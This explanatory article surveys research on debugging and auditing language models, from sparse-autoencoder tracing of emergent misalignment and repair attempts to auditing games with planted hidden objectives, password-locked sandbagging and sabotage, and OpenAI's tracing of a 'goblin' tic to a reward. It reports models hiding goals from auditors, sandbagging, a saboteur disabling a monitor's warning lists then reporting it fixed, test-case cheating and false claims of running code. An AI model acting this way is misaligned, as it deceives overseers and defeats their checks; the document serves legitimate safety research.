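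Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published in December 2025, therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on the answer. "Latent" is another word for a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Their method needs only the faulty model. It starts with a prompt and a bad answer that the model has given to it. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of that answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. At token t of the prompt, the activations are a_t, and the product a_t · d_i measures how far they point in the direction d_i of feature i. Suppose one could set this quantity to its average over many prompts, ā · d_i. The loss would change by

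ΔL_(i,t) = L(with a_t · d_i replaced by ā · d_i) − L(unchanged)

If the loss goes up, the feature was making the bad answer more likely. Computing this directly would require a separate run of the model for each feature, so the researchers use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near its current value:

ΔL_(i,t) ≈ −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here g_t is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each activation. A single gradient calculation is enough for all the features.

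Suppose two features are both 2 units above their averages. For the first, the slope is −0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Returning that feature to its average would raise the loss by 0.4 and cut the probability of the bad answer by about a third. For the second, the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the feature doesn't affect the answer, even though it is as active as the first. The approximation is poor when the slope changes a lot between the feature's actual value and its average.

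To isolate the bad behaviour, the researchers repeated the calculation for a good answer to the same prompt, subtracted the result and averaged the differences over 35 such pairs from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Steering with the 100 highest-scoring features changed the misalignment rate more often, and by more on average, than steering with the 100 features whose activation had risen most. Using 148 pairs, they found the same for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

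The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active in long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produced violent and extreme rhetoric, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. It increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature they tested. This resembles tracing two bug reports to one function, but the comparison is limited. The earlier study ranked the toxic persona first, so which feature looks most responsible depends at least partly on the model and the method. The new method also needs examples of the fault, and researchers still have to confirm the result by steering.

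### Could something simpler have found it?

Training a sparse autoencoder with millions of features takes a lot of computing power, and on some tasks methods that need little do better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two small open models from Google. One task was to steer the model to include a given concept in its answers while still following the user's instructions in fluent English. The other was to detect the concept in a text.

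| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference in means takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples but no second network. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection.

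Bad feature labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917, but its steering score did not improve. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded with a new way of labelling features, based on the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With those labels, steering came close to the LoRA score but still trailed prompting. However, they kept only the features that best matched a tag, which is an easier test than starting from a fixed list of concepts. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and doubt its value in finished products.

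A co-author of *AxBench* raised a deeper objection in notes on a Stanford website accompanying a comic rap about the dispute. An autoencoder can represent a concept as one feature or divide it among several, and its training does not determine which is right, so it is risky to treat any one feature as the cause of a fault.

For GPT-4o, the simpler approach would have found a cause too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who averaged the activations for aligned and misaligned answers in a smaller model and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models less misaligned. So finding a direction that controls this fault doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's advantage was that its features came with examples of text in which they were active, which let researchers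 identify villains and sarcasm before anyone had thought of testing for them. Wang and colleagues say this let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. *AxBench* cannot measure that advantage because it supplies the concepts in advance.

### The repair

The simplest repair was further fine-tuning, which did not use the features. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples per step. Misalignment fell from 17.7 per cent to 4.1 per cent after ten steps and to 0.1 per cent after thirty steps, or 120 examples. The remaining 0.1 per cent was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent after 35 steps.

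By Barez and colleagues' proposed measure of debugging utility, the explanation therefore contributed little to this repair, because a developer could have tried training on good examples without knowing about personas. Steering does depend on knowing a useful direction, but its record as a repair is mixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty reduced this only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. OpenAI compares steering with a single vector to a "blunt instrument" in its summary of the GPT-4o work.

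Retraining also differs from a programmer's fix. Replacing `>` with `>=` in the discount function removed the error, but further fine-tuning counteracts the effects of the bad examples and is not guaranteed to reverse the changes they made. The original results suggest that some of those changes remained. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

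Dubiński and colleagues tested the repair more thoroughly. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions almost disappeared. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the input look more like the insecure code training data. The model now gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The repair had removed most of the misalignment, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed what was left.

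Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid the fault even better. GPT-4o models trained on up to 90 per cent insecure code, with ordinary conversations making up the rest, gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With the Python prompt, the model trained on 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

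In ordinary code terms, the training seems to have left the faulty branch in place and narrowed the condition that triggers it. This also changes how to interpret Betley's teaching control. When Dubiński and colleagues made the test questions resemble requests for teaching material, a version of the newer GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

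The speed of the recovery may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. It seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples, and further bad training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. They studied only one small model, so their result does not overturn the one for GPT-4o, but it shows that a superficial difference between datasets can make a model seem repaired.

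Developers might do better to prevent the fault than to repair it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million responses, finds that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned the task. Stopping early can therefore preserve the new skill without the wider misalignment. This helps when the developer wants the model to learn the narrow task, but a model that has learned to write insecure code will still write it.

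### Editing the weights

The closest equivalent to changing a line of code would be to change selected weights by hand. Researchers have tried this mostly with facts. ROME, a method from 2022, treats an MLP as a memory, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. A vector k representing the subject of a sentence goes in, and a vector representing something about that subject comes out. If W is the table of weights, the output is Wk. To make the output v instead, the simplest edit is

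W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v. But for another subject q, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k). This change is zero only if q is at right angles to k, which is not true of most subjects in a model that packs many features into few dimensions. ROME uses a refined version of this edit that disturbs common inputs less. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers.

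By 2024, researchers had found that the side effects of edits accumulated. *KLOD* (2026) cites studies in which models forgot earlier edits as new ones were added, and became worse at reasoning and answering questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that even single edits were less successful than they had seemed. MEMIT succeeded on 93 per cent of edits under the field's usual scoring, but on only 55 per cent when the test resembled real use.

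Newer methods have reduced the damage without eliminating it. *MedKIT* (2026) reports that inserting medical knowledge with MEMIT or the more recent AlphaEdit altered related facts and weakened general abilities. Methods that store the new knowledge in a separate memory and leave the original weights alone preserved neighbouring facts much better. *FisherEdit* (2026) also found that AlphaEdit lowered scores on programming and science questions. Its own method, which penalises changes to weights that matter for other tasks, kept those scores stable. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000 with this method.

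In 2026 Takehi and colleagues went further and had a general-purpose language model edit another model's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes their most striking result, in which the editor raised a small Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), follow-up studies traced the gain to stopping the model from getting stuck in loops while reasoning. The edit worked much like steering. When given the weights of two language models, the editor could not identify which one was sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users, until it was also given their attention patterns.

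*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for such editors, includes a kind of regression test that subtracts points for any loss on unrelated tasks. An improvement on one of these tasks does not offset a loss on another.

Editing the weights has so far failed to repair emergent misalignment. Nadaf tried three edits on an already misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none removed the tendency. After the most precise edit, about 97 per cent of the activation pattern responsible re-formed within the directions that the edit had cleared.

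Intervening during training worked better. Nadaf identified a few persona directions in the original model and removed them from its activations throughout the harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so this method would be of little use to a developer who wanted to teach it something. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried a similar approach with features from a sparse autoencoder. Blocking them prevented misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training. When the researchers searched the same layer again, they found new features that could steer the model towards misalignment.

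## Can auditors find a fault planted on purpose?

When the OpenAI team looked for the cause of GPT-4o's misalignment, they already knew what the fault was and how to trigger it, but a developer about to release a new model knows neither. The developer can run an alignment audit, a broad search for unwanted tendencies such as flattery, deception or a hidden goal. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been poor, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults to check against. So researchers plant a fault by training a known bad behaviour into a model, then see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

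Software testers used the same idea in the 1970s and called it fault seeding or "bebugging". If someone plants S faults in a program, and testers find s of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

N ≈ n × S / s

Suppose a colleague plants 20 faults in the online shop's code, and the testers find 15 of them, along with 30 real faults. They have found three quarters of the planted faults, so they have probably found about three quarters of the real ones too, which leaves about ten to find. The calculation assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. Gerald Weinberg, who described the practice in 1970, took the idea from a radar system that showed its operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. He conceded that programmers could not imitate real bugs as well as the system imitated aircraft.

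### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known test of this kind on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. During reinforcement learning, reward models score a model's answers in place of human judges. The researchers planted a fault by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

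*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. First, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that advise the user to see a doctor. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. One of the invented preferences helped with the hiding, since reward models supposedly gave very low scores to any answer admitting that this kind of training could have flaws.

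The other five preferences were held back to test whether the model had learned the general aim, in which case it would act on them too, or only 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and found that their model exploited preferences held back in this way.

Planting the fault took months. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange text with the model through an API, the interface that paying customers use, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said an audit of this kind takes a team a few days.

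Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that exposed the objective. They revealed features that were active when the model was pursuing its hidden objective, even on innocuous requests. Another technique did not require access to the activations. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal the objective when writing as the assistant, so they had it write the user's next message instead, which occasionally revealed it. Sheshadri and Gupta report that, in the original results, this technique revealed something about the reward models in 1.2 per cent of samples, while asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4 per cent.

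On the Llama copy, both tricks almost stopped working once the researchers trained the model to resist hostile questioning. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder did contain one suggestive feature, which was active where the model added an unneeded decimal point or urged the user to vote, and also on the invented documents about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody ran a game with this model, so we don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the clue.

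### Weights or training data?

The three winning teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the data. Testing this with people is difficult because anyone who has played the game once knows the answer, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore built automated auditors. These are language models that choose each step themselves and have tools for questioning the target, searching its training data and examining its activations.

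Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single automated investigator found the hidden objective in the Marks game in 13 per cent of runs. The investigator tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so these rates may not carry over to a new model.

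The investigator depended on data search and interpretability tools, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems that both kinds of access matter, because the sparse autoencoder it used had been trained on the same invented documents as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the investigators failed when they had an autoencoder trained without those documents, and suggest that the tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. An outside auditor who received only the weights would not have had an autoencoder trained on those documents.

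In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, on the same model. It has two parts, which both start as copies of that model. One turns a vector of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text must carry information from the activations. Automated auditors using the tool sometimes found the hidden objective without any training data. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the tool's explanations of the activations, which mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained only on general data did not reliably help.

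Access to the weights can therefore be enough, even without the data, but the result is less clear-cut for two reasons. The explanations often include false details, so an auditor has to look for recurring themes. The researchers also changed the rules for judging a win, because the older rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model.

More data did not always help either. Auditors that could search only the pre-training documents did better than auditors that could search all the training data. Those with access to everything looked mainly in the later training data, presumably because language models usually develop unwanted behaviors late in training, but the Oxford study was in the pre-training documents.

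### Telling faulty models from healthy ones

Every team in the Marks game examined a faulty model, so the game could not show how often auditors would wrongly judge a healthy model faulty. That rate matters to a developer deciding whether to delay a release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included healthy models, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One group trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three others to perform normally but behave oddly in harmless ways, such as using double negatives. A second group had to identify which models were sandbagging.

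The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three healthy models. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they had been trained to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their deliberate mistakes looked like genuine ones. Activation measurements suggested deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless oddities in healthy models produced the same signal.

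The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But it also improved some healthy models, and the auditors' final score was two out of five, worse than they could expect from tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues still recommend this kind of training as a precaution. Like the retraining of GPT-4o, it can repair a model even if nobody knows whether or where the model is faulty.

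### Petri and a test of Anthropic's own audit

Petri is an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the environment. It can invent tools, simulate their results and roll back the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the finished transcripts for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tool's first trial, in which 111 seed instructions drew deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour from a group of 14 leading models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

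The misbehaviour a tool finds does not show how much it misses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on models with planted faults. The team fine-tuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and added two versions without this training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to say which models were saboteurs.

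Bowman classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a monitoring program that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the program searched for, then reported that the service was fixed. In another, the model's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

Without Bowman, the automated part of the audit clearly identified only one of the three models with sabotage training. It had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were not visible in the overall averages and were missing from the summary report. The averages were harder to interpret because even the two models without sabotage training misbehaved more than the Claude model Anthropic was selling. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

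Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. They do not claim this for a model that hides its aims or recognises when someone is testing it. The British game supports their caution, because auditors there spent far longer on models whose trainers wanted to fool them and did much worse.

### Comparing the auditor's tools

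Each of these games used only a handful of models, too few to compare tools reliably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model received milder training against confessing and the other received stronger training.

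The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and each run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With only ordinary chat, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9 |
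| Starting the target's answer for it, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6 |
| Making the target write the user's message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2 |
| Making the target continue plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0 |

The most effective tools were methods of questioning the model, and interpretability tools did no better. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest targets, which had learned their faults from documents and had milder training against confessing. When the training against confessing was stronger, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with chat alone.

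Interpretability looks more useful in individual cases. The agent investigated one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. It found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to government regulation led it to ask about policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when a second model wrote varied prompts for it.

The second model mattered more than the form of the questions. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the three methods at the bottom of the table, it succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, no better than with chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like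 this, where a tool brings up the right evidence in a separate test but does not improve an audit.

Extra evidence could also distract the agent. When it had read Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were usually irrelevant. It detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected excessive concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios focus on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so they did not suit many of the planted behaviours.

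In other runs the agent had a good clue but failed to draw the conclusion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

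The target's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works.

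### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search a model and find no hidden goal, this will "provide some assurance". How much assurance it provides depends on whether success at finding planted faults predicts success at finding natural ones, as fault seeding assumes.

In ordinary software, the assumption has reasonable support. Researchers make small changes to a program, such as turning `>=` into `>`, and check whether tests that detect the change also detect real faults. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a study in which 73 per cent of real faults had a planted counterpart. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that nobody had previously checked this systematically for neural networks, where planted faults are popular partly because real ones are scarce and hard to reproduce.

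Even in code, planted faults can be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review computer chip designs. Some bugs were planted, and others were real mistakes that other language models had made while writing the code. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Estimating the miss rate from the planted bugs would therefore have given about a third of the true value. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug such as a swapped operator stands out, whereas a generated bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

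Planted faults in language models may also be too easy to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other, using only the first five tokens. When they added the difference back during generation, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista with recipes. An automated auditor given this evidence identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as auditors that could only chat with the models, and the details over 30 times better.

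Minder and colleagues think that such models have overfitted to one repeated theme, and warn that interpretability tools may work better on them than on models with broader training. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, though the model sometimes learned the planted behaviour less well. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for *AuditBench*, even though half of their example conversations were ordinary. If it applies there, the modest results for interpretability tools are more discouraging, because these models should have been easier for them to audit.

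Depending on the method, a planted fault may also be harder to find than an accidental one. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to deceive, as a malicious developer might, and say that sandbagging which arose by accident might be easier to detect. For instance, if a model had to plan its deception in written reasoning, that reasoning could reveal it. The models in the Marks game and *AuditBench* had extra training to deny their faults, which a model that learned to flatter by accident would not have had. However, Taylor and colleagues expect a password-locked model to recover its abilities more easily than one that withholds them for its own reasons, so their success with fine-tuning may overstate how well it would work on the second kind.

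Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, and the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are not a random sample of the faults that models have, so we can't use its success rates in the fault-seeding formula to estimate how many faults remain in a commercial model. The scoring also gives no credit for finding natural faults. Llama had quirks before the researchers changed it, and an agent that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would fail.

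A more direct check is to try the methods on faults that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The tool helped explain the fault, but people had already noticed the symptom.

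Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a way of finding behaviour that has not yet appeared. They write blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tune the model on them, but allow only a small random share of the trainable weights to change, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it openly. The measure is

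R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

Training too small a share of the weights teaches the model nothing, and training too large a share teaches any model the behaviour. With a share in between, the method separated seven *AuditBench* models from a model without the planted behaviours. It also worked on a natural fault in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with ordinary test prompts, but after they trained 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. R was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search of prompts had also failed to find in this model.

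The method needs permission to train the model, but not necessarily a copy of the weights, because a company could offer this kind of fine-tuning through its API. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also tests a suspicion the auditor already has, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had to discover what was wrong. An auditor who had never thought of false claims about running code would not have written the examples.

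## Tracing the goblins in GPT-5 models

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a complaint on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 quoted its phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". The fault was mostly harmless, and it was unusually easy to measure because a program can count a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company, again starting from a suspicion, traced the habit to a reward signal without reading the model's weights.

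### From a hunch to a count

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to count those words as well. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. No evaluation or training metric had pointed to the change. The increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for a few months.

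A program can find overused words by comparing the frequency of every word with a baseline, so nobody has to suspect a particular word first. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used this method to track excess vocabulary across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. The paper also warns that a raw count is not enough, because a word is a tic only if it has little to do with what the answer needs to say. OpenAI encountered this problem when it later looked for related words. It found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

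GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words more again. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets ChatGPT users choose a style. Each personality has its own system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. The one for "Nerdy" asked for "playful use of language" and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. All other responses, 97.5 per cent of the total, contained the remaining 33.3 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is

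(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as without it.

OpenAI took the clustering as evidence that a general internet trend was not the cause, since a trend should have affected all personalities more evenly. But the clustering does not show that training was responsible. A playful prompt might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about fantasy games more often than other users. There was reason to suspect training because the habit had grown from one model to the next.

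### Comparing answers instead of weights

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to go through answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. For each reward signal, the comparison amounts to

uplift = (average score with the words) − (average score without them)

Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fairy tale will produce more goblins than a tax question, and the fairy tales may also score higher or lower than the tax answers for reasons unrelated to goblins.

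The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. If the creature words had not affected the scores, the expected figure would be closer to half. Even a small bias in a reward can have a large effect if it is consistent over many training updates.

The 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the preference was. Two answers to the same task can also differ in many ways. Perhaps the ones with goblins were funnier, and the signal was rewarding the humour. A sharper test would be to replace "goblin" with "problem" in an answer and score it again. If the score fell, the signal would be rewarding the word itself. OpenAI identified the signal responsible, but it reports no such test and does not explain why the signal favoured creatures.

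The method was still much simpler than the search for the toxic persona in GPT-4o, which required a sparse autoencoder. It worked because OpenAI could search the scored answers for a particular word. The same method would not work for flattery or a hidden aim, because neither can be identified by a particular word.

In late April 2026, users noticed that OpenAI's published instructions for Codex told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, and they began to guess at the reason without any scored answers to examine. Arena, a site where people compare models, confirmed the trend from its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. For *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user spent about an hour trying to reproduce the habit and failed. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for its favourite word beginning with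 G and ending in N, it never chose "goblin", although GPT-5.2 did so in eight of ten attempts. The user concluded that the evidence counted against training on human feedback as the cause, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation, which attributed the habit to training.

These tests used prompts that called for the word directly, whereas the models used it as a metaphor in longer answers. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a pattern that appears in only a small share of answers.

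### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also turned up in conversations without that prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond the prompt, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1 to 3 per cent with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent without it.

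This kind of transfer is plausible because the model uses the same weights under every system prompt, so an update that makes goblins more probable under one prompt can make them more probable under all of them. But the two rates would also rise together if something else in the training, such as another reward or a batch of goblin-filled examples, had raised both.

An experiment prompted by the case suggests that how far a habit spreads depends on what the model had already learned. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, with a fixed system prompt before every example. The habit hardly spread when the prompt described a persona.

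| Training | Goblins with the persona prompt (%) | Goblins with other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Once a model had picked up the habit in ordinary conversation, further training under a persona prompt raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points (last two rows). One of the persona prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and training with that alone left the goblins almost as confined as in the first row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects of training spread more widely when the prompt evokes a character close to the model's default one. In their experiments, the behaviour tended to generalise more narrowly when the two characters were further apart, as measured from activations before training (the correlation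 was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another).

These models learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward. The same paper includes one reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model could earn full marks on programming problems by supplying its own worthless test. The researchers trained it only under a prompt for an expert programmer. After training, it cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers with that prompt and 41.8 per cent with no system prompt. So a reward applied in one setting can change behaviour in another, although an expert programmer may be closer to a model's usual character than an unapologetic nerd is.

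OpenAI describes a second route by which goblins could reach ordinary conversations, through the reuse of a model's own answers. It works as a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
2. The model produces more answers with goblins as training continues.
3. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
4. The model becomes more likely to write about goblins, including in the next set of answers.

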